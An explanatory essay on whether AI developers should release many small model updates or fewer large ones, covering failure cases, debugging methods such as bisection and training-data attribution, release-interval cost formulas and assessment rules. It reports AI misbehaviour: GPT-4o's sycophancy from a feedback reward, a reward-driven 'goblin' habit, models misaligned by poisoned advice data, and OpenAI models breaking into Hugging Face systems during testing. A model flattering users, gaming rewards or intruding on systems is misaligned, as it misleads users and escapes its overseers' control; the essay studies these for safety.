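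A change can have wide effects even without any training. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and expressed antisemitic views on the social network X, as PolitiFact reported. xAI said that a code update on 7 July had accidentally added outdated instructions to the system and was live for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). One of the instructions told Grok to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" (Storyboard18, *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*). xAI also said that the update had made Grok draw on existing posts by X users, including extremist ones.

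If xAI's account is right, a few sentences of instructions were enough to cause one of the best-known chatbot failures. But the account comes from the company responsible, and Musk had announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok, so the instructions may not have been the only recent change. In a similar case, a one-line prompt change lowered the scores of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

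### Defects and hazardous capabilities

All the failures described so far are defects, meaning unintended faults that a later release can repair. xAI removed the outdated code, and OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins. Smaller releases may make defects easier to find and fix.

A hazardous capability can be the intended improvement itself, as with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then build an exploit, a way of using the weakness to make the program do something it should not. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concludes that the model was a major advance in building exploits. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, the analysis placed the model about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13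 months.

Anthropic could have divided that gain among several smaller releases, but users would have had the same skill after the last one. It also could not fix the skill like a bug, because defenders use it to find and fix weaknesses. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in software vulnerability disclosures after Mythos. The danger therefore depends heavily on exposure, meaning who has access, and on how much time defenders have had to prepare, but only indirectly on batch size.

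The two kinds of hazard can also make each other worse. A defect such as a tendency to deceive can do more damage in a model that is also good at breaking into computers.

### How small gains can cross a threshold

Several small gains can add up to a sudden change in what a model can do. As a hypothetical example, suppose a cyberattack succeeds only if all six of its stages succeed, and each stage succeeds or fails independently. At first, a model completes each stage 5% of the time. Each of the next six releases raises the success rate of a different stage to 90%.

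| Releases so far | Average success on a single stage | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | almost 0% |
| 3 | 48% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 62% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 76% | 3% |
| 6 | 90% | 53% |

Each release raises the average by about 14 points and multiplies the chance of a successful attack by 18. After five releases the attack succeeds 3% of the time, and after the sixth it succeeds more than half the time, even though the sixth improvement is no larger than the others.

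A developer that tests each stage separately and compares each model only with the one before would see six similar gains and no special reason to worry about the last. Testing the whole attack would give some warning, because the success rate rises from 0.16% to 3% with the fifth release. If the developer released all six improvements together, the same test would show a jump from almost nothing to 53%. That would be hard to overlook before release, but outsiders would have had no earlier version to learn from.

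The threshold also depends on the attacker. Someone who can easily make 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time after the fifth release, so the attack is already feasible for them.

Something similar happened with Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It tested one version of Mythos Preview before deployment, then received a newer checkpoint, a later snapshot of the same model. The newer checkpoint was the first to complete both ranges. The model's name stayed the same, so an outsider judging by the name would have missed the change.

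### What a developer could measure instead

Small training runs probably change a model less on average than large ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) found that further post-training of an assistant on small amounts of data caused little forgetting and little improvement, while larger amounts had mixed effects. But the exceptions are serious enough that a developer shouldn't skip safety tests because an update looks small. To establish that a release is small, the developer has to measure how the model's behaviour has changed.

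The most direct way to measure defects is to give the old and new versions the same tasks many times and report improvements and regressions separately. The developer also needs to know how much a single version varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave inconsistent answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. Testing each question once takes little compute but is unreliable. In Cacioli's comparison of the two Llama models, it missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed. Xu and Wu's more thorough method required 135,000 responses for 900 questions and three models.

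The developer should also keep an older version as a fixed reference, because comparing each version only with its predecessor would miss slow drift, such as the increase in goblins over several releases. Some of the test prompts should resemble the new training data, because misalignment persisted on such prompts after corrective training.

Hazardous capabilities need a different test. It should measure whether the new model can complete a dangerous task from beginning to end, given as many attempts as a real attacker could make, and it should apply however little the model has improved since the last release.

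## Finding which change caused a failure

By comparing the answers of two versions, a developer can learn that a release made its model worse, but not which change was responsible. A developer that knows the cause can remove that change and keep the rest. Otherwise it has to withdraw the whole release or patch the symptoms. Software engineers have good methods for finding the cause, and part of the case against large batches depends on how well those methods work for AI models.

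### Halving the suspects

The simplest method is bisection, which uses repeated tests to halve the set of changes that could have caused the failure. Git, the program most developers use to record changes to their code, has a command for it. The developer names a version that works and a later one that fails, and the command picks versions in between to test until only one change is left.

Suppose the developer ships its six improvements, one from each month from January to June, in a single release on 30 June. The release fails, although the previous version worked, and one improvement is the cause. The developer first tests a version with only the January, February and March improvements. If it fails, the cause is one of those three; otherwise it is one of the other three. Testing one of the three remaining candidates either finds the cause or leaves two, and a third test decides between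 them, so three tests are always enough. Doubling the number of changes adds one test, so a thousand changes take at most ten.

Bisection rests on three assumptions. The developer must be able to build a version with some of the changes and not others, the test must give the same result every time it is run on the same version, and a single change must have caused the failure.

The second assumption often fails even in ordinary software, where some tests pass or fail partly by chance. If each test is right 90% of the time, three tests are all right only 73% of the time. Johnston and Nickell (2021) warn in *Flake-Aware Culprit Finding* that plain bisection is unreliable with such tests and that repeating every test takes a lot of resources. Their system instead uses each test's record of inconsistency to estimate how likely each change is to be the cause. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* presents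 a similar method from Google, which also starts from information about which changes are most likely to be faulty. On more than 13,000 broken tests at the company, it located the faulty change more accurately than bisection did.

### When two changes clash

Bisection also doesn't work if the February and May improvements each work alone but fail together. Each half of the release then passes its test, although the whole release fails. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) calls this interference and offers a method, delta debugging, that can handle it.

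Delta debugging splits the changes into two halves and tests each. If one half fails, the search continues inside it. If both halves work, the failure needs something from each, so the method searches the first half with the whole second half left in place, and then does the reverse. In the example, it takes eight tests:

| Test | Improvements included | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January, February, March | Works | |
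| 2 | April, May, June | Works | Both halves are involved |
| 3 | January, plus April to June | Works | |
| 4 | February and March, plus April to June | Fails | February or March is involved |
| 5 | February, plus April to June | Fails | February is involved |
| 6 | January to March, plus April | Works | |
| 7 | January to March, plus May and June | Fails | May or June is involved |
| 8 | January to March, plus May | Fails | May is involved |

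Eight tests is more than three, but a blind search could need far more. Six changes form 15 pairs and 64 combinations, including the version with none of the changes and the version with all six.

Zeller shows that the method needs fewer than two tests per change in the worst case, if three conditions hold. Adding more changes to a failing version must not make it work again. The failure must have only one cause, not two separate changes that could each produce it. And every combination of changes must give a version that the developer can test. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) describes a later version of the method that can need up to n² + 3n tests for n changes, or 54 for six. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) notes that the conditions may not hold in practice. When they don't, engineers settle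 for a set of changes that are all needed for the failure, even if a smaller set exists.

Zeller's main example was a new release of GDB, a tool for finding bugs, that had stopped working with one of his own programs. The release had changed 178,000 lines. Zeller had no record of the individual changes, so his software divided the changed lines into 8,721 pieces. Most combinations of pieces would not produce a working program, and the search took 470 tests and 48 hours. Grouping the pieces by directory, file and shared names reduced this to 289 tests and 20 hours. The cause was a change in the wording of one message, from "arguments" to "argument list", which Zeller's program could not interpret.

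In his other example, Zeller did have a record of when each change was made. With this record, he needed 12 tests and 58 minutes to find which of 344 pieces caused the failure, compared with 31 tests when he ignored the dates. A developer can keep such a record whether it releases each change immediately or saves them up for a large batch. For ordinary software with a reliable test, a large batch may therefore add only about an hour of computing to the search.

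### What the newest change tells a developer

With incremental release, the same interactions arise, but each new one involves the newest change. In the example, the clash appears in May, when the May improvement joins the February one. If the April version worked, either May's improvement is faulty by itself or it clashes with something already there. Counting only single faults and clashes between two changes, that leaves five possible explanations, compared with 21 for the June batch (six single faults and 15 pairs).

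The incremental developer can also withdraw the May improvement immediately and find out later what it conflicted with. Removing the improvement stops the failure even if it only exposed an older fault.

This advantage shrinks if the developer is slow to notice failures. If a fault appears in January but the developer notices it only after the April release, any of four improvements could be the cause. The developer can narrow them down by testing the older versions, if it has kept them and can reproduce the failure.

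### OANDA's bank clients

OANDA updated its own currency-trading system continuously and also supplied the system to several large banks. The banks did not allow continuous updates, so each of their deployments contained thousands of changes. Savor and colleagues therefore saw the same software under both schedules. They report that failures in the banks' deployments were significantly harder to trace to a root cause. By the time these failures occurred, OANDA's developers were working on software several generations newer, and they resented repairing code that was already obsolete. Staff were also more anxious about the large deployments and tested them much more extensively.

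The researchers are reporting their own experience, and they call their lessons subjective. OANDA, unlike Facebook, kept no database of failures that could have been used to measure the difference. Several things also differed between the cases compared. The banks ran customised versions on their own computers, which could have made faults harder to reproduce. The developers' memories faded because of the hold-back time, which would have been a problem even if each delayed deployment had contained a single change. Since 12 tests are enough to bisect 4,000 changes, the number of changes may have mattered less than these other difficulties.

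### Good changes that failed together

In a well-documented failure in April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users, and fresher data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself, but its early assessment was that each may have helped make the combined model sycophantic.

One of the changes was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory feature also made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

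An invented example shows how harmless changes could add up in this way. Suppose the primary signal keeps flattery under control as long as it has at least half the total weight. It starts with 65 points out of 100, and each of three changes adds 12 points to other signals. Its share falls to 58% after one change, 52% after two, and 48% after three. The model would pass a test for flattery with any one or two of the changes but fail with all three. Removing any one of them would fix the problem, so none can be singled out as the cause.

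OpenAI did test the combined model. Its evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI overruled them because of the positive results from users. (How much a user trial can detect is a separate statistical question.)

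By the Sunday after the rollout, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night, it tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed the flattery along with whatever the update had improved. If OpenAI had shipped the changes separately, it might have been able to withdraw one and keep the others.

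The case supports the argument against batching, but it does not show that smaller releases would have prevented the failure. In the invented example, three separate releases would have led to the same sycophantic model. The first two would each have made the model a little more flattering, and OpenAI might not have noticed because it was not measuring flattery. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about post-training, blames this lack of measurement. He argues that OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it expanded its evaluations, and that reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever reward is easiest to raise.

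OpenAI's explanation is also provisional. The company published it within a week of the rollback and does not describe any experiment in which it retrained the model without one of the changes. Such an experiment would show whether the combination caused the failure or the new feedback signal alone would have been enough.

### Small changes that hid one another

Two failures at Anthropic show that the cause of a failure can be hard to find even when releases are small. According to Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem, three separate faults in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse that August and September. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change to the way Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised the share to 16%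 in the worst hour of 31 August. In late August, a wrong setting began to put stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. Another update exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip.

Each fault produced different symptoms on different machines at a different rate, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Early reports were also hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback, and Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users described.

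Something similar happened the next spring with Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

| Change | In use in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model thinks | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | A bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive |
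| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | One coding evaluation fell by 3% |

The first two changes overlapped for twelve days, and the third arrived six days after Anthropic had fixed the second. Because each change affected different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems.

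The second change was the hardest to trace. Anthropic meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the software cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without remembering why it had made its earlier choices. Reviews by people and software missed the bug, as did several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments then made the investigation harder. One ran only on internal systems, and the other, which changed how the tool displayed Claude's thinking, hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the customer version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

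The third change, an instruction added to the system prompt, shipped on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so a user who noticed worse code could easily have blamed the model. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no drop in test scores. It found the problem only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. Both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6 did worse with the instruction.

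These cases show that a developer releasing step by step learns little from the order of its releases if it makes a new change before seeing the effects of the last one. Users experience everything that is live at the time, so several small releases in a short period can act like a batch. The cases do not show that a single large release would have been safer, since it could have contained the same faults among more possible causes. Anthropic's own remedies include gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change stays in limited use before wider release. Both delay some improvements.

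Better tools could shorten the search. When Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the clearing bug once it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

### When a change cannot be taken out

All the faults Anthropic described were in the software, settings or instructions around the model, so engineers could remove each one and test the result within the same product. The effect of a reward signal or a set of training examples can't be removed from a finished model in this way, because training spreads it across the model's weights. To find out how GPT-4o would behave without the thumbs-up signal, OpenAI would have to repeat at least part of the training.

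Each test in a bisection may therefore require a training run, whereas rebuilding GDB took Zeller's computer about six minutes. If a round of post-training takes a week (an invented figure), the eight tests in the February and May example would take eight weeks if done one after another. The developer could instead do six training runs at once, leaving a different improvement out of each. Only the runs without February's or May's improvement would work, which would identify the clash in one week. But if two improvements each caused the failure independently, all six runs would fail, because each would still include at least one of them.

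Chance increases the number of training runs needed, because two runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models for each version of their data, combining four random starting points with three orders of the examples. Doing each of the six runs 12 times would take 72 runs. Detecting a large effect would take fewer repetitions, but detecting a subtle change in tone could well take all 12.

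For tracing failures, incremental release has an advantage in AI that it lacks in ordinary software. A developer that finishes and releases a new model each month from January has six models by the end of June. If it discovers in July that the latest model flatters users, it can ask all six the same questions and see when the flattery began, without any new training. A developer that trains all six months of improvements into one model has only that model to test. It could train and save intermediate models without releasing them, but would then give up part of the savings from batching.

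Comparing versions can show roughly when a behavior changed without showing what caused it. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, but the company didn't connect the increase to the "Nerdy" personality until after it released GPT-5.4 the following March. Few responses used that personality, but they contained 66.7% of the mentions and used the word at about 80 times the rate of other responses. OpenAI then compared how its reward signals scored training answers that did and didn't mention goblins, and traced the habit to the reward for that personality.

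This method of finding the cause took far fewer resources than retraining the model, but it came too late for the next release, GPT-5.5. That model had already started training, and some of its training examples contained goblins. OpenAI suspects a loop in which a model picks up a habit, writes answers that contain it, and then learns from those answers. Removing the original reward would not undo what a later model had learned from them. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

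### What ablations cost

The most dependable way to find out what a training change does is an ablation, in which a developer trains the model with and without the change and compares the results. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* gives an unusually detailed breakdown of the computing time used for SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters. The main pretraining run used 276,480 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for one hour). Ablations used another 115,200, and debugging after a problem that forced a restart used 46,080. Together, the ablations and debugging used 58% as much computing time as the main run.

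The team ran more than 100 ablations, so each used less than half a percent of the compute for the main run. It could run this many because it tested many of its choices on a smaller model with a shorter training run. But a change may behave differently at full size, just as training on insecure code misaligned stronger models more than weaker ones.

Because changes can interact, Hugging Face advises developers to make them one at a time and then try them in combination, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Checking six improvements individually takes six ablations, and checking every pair takes another 15. Ablations also show only the effects that the evaluations measure, so a developer that does not measure flattery will not find the change that causes it.

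### Tracing a fault to the training data

Another approach, training-data attribution, tries to identify which training examples caused a behaviour without retraining the model to test each one. Many methods estimate the influence of an example m on a behaviour φ with the formula −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓₘ. Here ∇φ describes how the behaviour changes with the model's weights, and ∇ℓₘ describes how the model's error on example m changes with them. H describes how the total training error curves around the finished model, which determines how far the weights would move if the example counted for more. H is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it or leave it out.

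Paulo and colleagues checked such estimates by retraining. They trained an open model, OLMo 3, on thousands of examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the highest estimated influence lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. The estimates were informative, but they did not identify a small group of examples whose removal would solve the problem. A random 5% of the examples was enough to produce about as much misalignment as the full set. Delta debugging requires a failure to have only one cause, but here many separate groups of examples could each produce it. The most influential examples also differed from one model to another, so a developer can't simply reuse the results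 from an older model.

The results were better for a fault that arose by accident. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied an earlier open model, OLMo 2, which had learned during post-training to obey some harmful requests if they came with an instruction about format, such as a word limit. The training set contained 378,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The method measures how the model's internal activity differs between refusing and obeying, then searches for training pairs with a similar difference. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Pairs from four of the 20 AI models that wrote the training data contributed especially strongly to the behaviour, and removing them cut it by 84%.

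Once Goodfire had built this method, ranking the whole training set with it cost about $30, compared with $320 for an influence-based method and $500 for asking another AI model to judge each pair. None of these prices includes retraining, which is still necessary to confirm the cause. Cleve and Zeller write that analysis can rule out a cause but "only testing can show its presence". Goodfire sells tools for this kind of work, so it has a commercial interest in good results.

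In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried several attribution methods on seven broad habits of OLMo 3, such as using bold text or presenting both sides of an argument. For almost all of the habits, removing the highest-scoring 10% of training examples worked no better than removing 10% at random. The main exception was refusing harmful requests. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings", yet removing the top 10% did not stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid. Even removing all the bold markers from the training text did not make the model use less bold.

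Rosser and Lee suspect that the model learned many of these habits in an earlier stage of training, and that almost any training as an assistant brought them out. Training it only on coding problems produced the same habits, though some were weaker and refusal did not increase. If they are right, a developer could search the data in its latest release for a cause that isn't there. Their experiment used a short training run on about 1% of the original data, so a full run might give different results.

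The methods did work when Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice into 6,000 harmless conversations. An AI judge picked out 97% of the bad examples, and removing the examples it picked eliminated the misalignment. Many tests of attribution use planted faults like this because, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out, nobody knows the true causes in real training data. Good results on planted faults may therefore overstate how well a method would explain a failure like GPT-4o's.

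A developer may also be able to find a fault before training. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports predictions that explained about 90% of the variation in how a preference dataset changed a model's behaviours. The method found some problems that few people would think to test for, including flattery that appeared only in response to nonsensical physics questions. If such predictions also work for the largest models, they would weaken the case against batching, because a developer could look for bad combinations of data before paying for a training run. But Goodfire's changes only partly reduced two of the problems it found, the physics flattery and invented web links.

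In all this work, the researchers could read the datasets they were studying. Ai2 (2026), the institute that makes OLMo, says Goodfire could trace the faults because it had the individual training examples, copies of the model saved during training, and instructions for repeating the training. OpenAI and Anthropic have these materials for their own models, but their customers do not. A company whose product breaks after a model update can compare the old and new versions and return to the old one if it is still available, but it has to rely on the developer to find out which training change was responsible.

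## Testing costs and the best interval between releases

Small releases make failures easier to trace. The strongest argument for fewer, larger releases is that some of the work of releasing a model stays much the same however little the model has changed. The developer has to run its evaluations, give red teams and outside testers time with the model, and write up the results. Customers have to check that their own products still work. If a developer ships six times in half a year instead of once, it and its customers have to do all this six times.

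Customers' share of the testing can be large. Xu and Wu's method for finding questions that a new version reliably gets wrong required 45,000 responses per model. A customer that applied it to every new version would need 270,000 responses for six small releases and 45,000 for a single large release.

### How long to wait

A formula that manufacturers have long used to choose batch sizes also applies to AI releases. Let F be the fixed cost of one release and T the number of months between releases, so releasing costs F/T per month on average. Let d be the cost of holding back one month's worth of improvements for one month. If improvements arrive steadily, each waits T/2 months on average, so waiting costs dT/2 per month. The total cost per month is F/T + dT/2.

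A longer interval lowers the cost of releasing and raises the cost of waiting. The total is lowest where the two costs are equal, at T = √(2F/d).

Suppose that testing a release takes 600 tester-days (one tester-day is one person's work for a day) and that the loss from waiting is equivalent to 300 tester-days. All figures in this example are invented.

| Months between releases | Cost of releasing, per month | Cost of waiting, per month | Total |
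|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 150 | 750 |
| 2 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| 3 | 200 | 450 | 650 |
| 4 | 150 | 600 | 750 |
| 6 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The best interval is two months. If automation cut the fixed cost to 150 tester-days, the best interval would be one month and the total would fall to 300. The best interval is proportional to the square root of the fixed cost, so the fixed cost has to fall by three quarters to halve the interval. The interval doesn't need to be exact, since releasing twice or half as often as is best raises the total by only a quarter.

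The result depends just as much on the loss from waiting. If d were 75 instead of 300, the best interval would be four months. For a hazardous capability, delay may even help, because it gives defenders time to prepare. If that benefit outweighed what users lost by waiting, d would be negative, and the best interval under the formula would be as long as possible.

A developer may also release too often if others do much of the testing. Suppose that outside testers and customers bear 450 of the 600 tester-days. A developer that counts only its own 150 would release every month, and the total burden on everyone would be 750, compared with 600 if it released every two months. A developer could also release too rarely, because users bear much of the burden of waiting, but a developer with competitors has good reason to take that burden seriously.

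### Adding the cost of diagnosis

The formula leaves out the cost of tracing failures, although easier tracing was the main advantage of small releases. Including this cost does not always change the best interval. If it is proportional to batch size, tracing failures in a release with two months of gains costs twice as much as in a release with one month of gains, but there are half as many releases. The monthly cost of tracing is then the same at every interval, so the best interval is still two months.

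Diagnosis shortens the best interval only if the work it requires grows faster than the batch. Clashes between changes could cause this, since the number of pairs that might clash rises roughly with the square of the number of changes. Suppose that diagnosis takes an average of 150 tester-days for a one-month release and rises with the square of the interval, to 600 for a two-month release. This adds 150T tester-days of work per month, where T is the interval in months, and the best interval falls from 2 months to about 1.4. If the work rises with the cube of the interval instead, the best interval is about 1.1 months.

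Where bisection works, the effort of diagnosis grows more slowly than the size of the batch, which slightly favours longer intervals. Easier diagnosis is therefore a stronger reason for small releases in AI training, where bisection is expensive and can fail, than in ordinary software with a reliable test.

### When testers run short of time

The formula assumes that a developer can always buy the testing it needs, but skilled testers are scarce. If a team can supply 300 tester-days a month and each release needs 600, a monthly schedule gives each release half the testing it needs. The developer spends no more on testing than it would with a release every two months, but more faults go undetected.

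The first version of Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks, published in 2023, required a thorough assessment of the company's models every three months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing", and in October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) adds that one round of tests finished three days late and that the extra days produced better evaluations. Some tests also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step, though Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have made it greatly underestimate its models.

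This is good evidence that testing too often can make testing worse. But it concerns the time between full assessments, which a developer can set separately from the time between releases.

Outside testers have even less time. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks with a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits, so they can't run large evaluations before launch.

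Harder tests are also expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a benchmark with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

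Only some of this supports larger releases. A developer can use the same benchmark for several releases, at least until someone publishes or repairs its flaws. The short testing periods may also have another cause. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that testers depend on companies for voluntary access and so have to stay on good terms with them. He attributes the short periods and restricted access to this dependence. A company that launched only twice a year could still give outsiders just three days to test.

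Some kinds of checking take longer than the usual gap between launches. When Anthropic sends a periodic Risk Report to outside reviewers, it asks for comments within 30 days, but its launches in 2026 came 24 days apart on average. If reviewers spent 30 days on each launch, one at a time, they would fall steadily behind.

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra was similarly slow. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. Settling this question took 25 days, about as long as the company's average gap between launches, although OpenAI was also strengthening its safeguards during that time.

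### Making each test cheaper

A developer facing high testing costs can reduce them instead of releasing less often. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* that new reasoning methods allowed it to release better models more often, so it needed evaluations that could keep up. It therefore runs automated "scalable evaluations" for dangerous capabilities on every model the framework covers. It adds "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or studies in a biology laboratory, when its Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence.

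Automation lowers F in the formula and so shortens the best interval. But the automated tests measure only proxies for a dangerous capability, and the deep dives that check those proxies are still slow and expensive. A developer that releases every month can run the automated tests each time but will probably have to do the deep dives less often.

Small releases can also reuse more of the earlier work. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those already in place. If the amount of testing is proportional to how much has changed, its monthly cost, like that of diagnosis, is the same at any interval, so testing costs give developers no reason to batch. But even a small update can have wide effects, so the developer has to do some testing on each one to find out how much more it needs.

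### The proposal for two to four launches a year

In July 2026 the writer Grant Harvey proposed that AI companies make only one major launch every three to six months. With the invented waiting cost of 300 tester-days, this interval would be best only if each release had a fixed cost of 1,350 to 5,400 tester-days. That is far more than the 600 in the example, but it might be realistic if it included the work of every outside tester, customer and security team that has to respond to a launch.

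Outside testers would benefit the most, because they often work with several developers. At the average rates for 2026, an organisation that tested every Anthropic and OpenAI launch would face a new one every twelve or thirteen days, although some of these are cheaper models that may not need full testing. If each company launched four times a year, the organisation would have six or seven weeks between launches. The limit would also have to apply to all the leading companies, since one that slowed down by itself would lose customers to the others.

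The main objection is that the proposal limits launches but not development. A company could keep training more capable models, use them internally, and test them in dangerous ways. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, made this point shortly before Harvey's article appeared. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios. In his view, a capable model with bad goals would already do harm during training or internal evaluations.

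An incident that same month supports him. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during safety testing, so a limit on launches would not have prevented it. In August, OpenAI cited the incident as a reason to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

This objection shows that a launch limit would not be enough, but the limit would still give outside testers, customers and defenders more time before each public release. It could do harm if improvements built up between releases and arrived in larger batches, or if companies neglected the dangers of internal use because they were complying with the rule.

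It would also be hard to define a "major" launch. A company could make four major launches a year and deliver most of its improvements through updates between them. Existing rules on when a developer must reassess a model have the same problem.

### Which changes require a new assessment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards do not address. This includes every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if those changes mean the earlier reports no longer apply. An incremental update is covered if it brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability, which OpenAI cannot know without some measurement. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear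 cases.

Under the version of its policy effective from July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. This main assessment is no longer tied to individual releases. Between reports, the company must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish a separate analysis for certain internal models within 30 days.

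In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet their legal obligations. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of this code, a developer must make a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and another if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. For example, further post-training, access to new tools, or more computing power for each answer requires a new assessment if it materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model.

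The code limits this work by letting developers reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still valid and run lighter, automated evaluations at chosen points between full assessments.

*California SB 53* (2025) leaves more decisions to the developer. It requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report, and their safety frameworks must explain how they decide when a modification is substantial. The law does not prescribe particular tests, but it requires these large developers to follow their own frameworks.

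The rules can apply to a change that involves no new model. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card, the document that reports its safety tests, to cover Dots, a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra (OpenAI, 2026). An agent that works continuously can create risks that the same model did not create in a chat window.

### Small steps that add up

A rule based on the size of a change needs a baseline, and that baseline determines whether a series of small releases can avoid a full assessment.

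An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of a model if its "effective compute" had risen at least fourfold. Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both the computing and the efficiency multiplies effective compute by nine.

Suppose a developer fully assesses a model in December and then releases a new version each month, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before.

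| Release | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the December model |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| February | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| March | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| April | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |
| May | 1.5 times | 7.6 times |
| June | 1.5 times | 11.4 times |

If the developer compares each version only with the previous one, it never reaches the fourfold trigger, even though the June model has more than eleven times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model. If it compares each version with that model instead, it must do a full assessment in April. A developer that released all six improvements together in June would reach the trigger under either comparison, but would do the assessment two months later.

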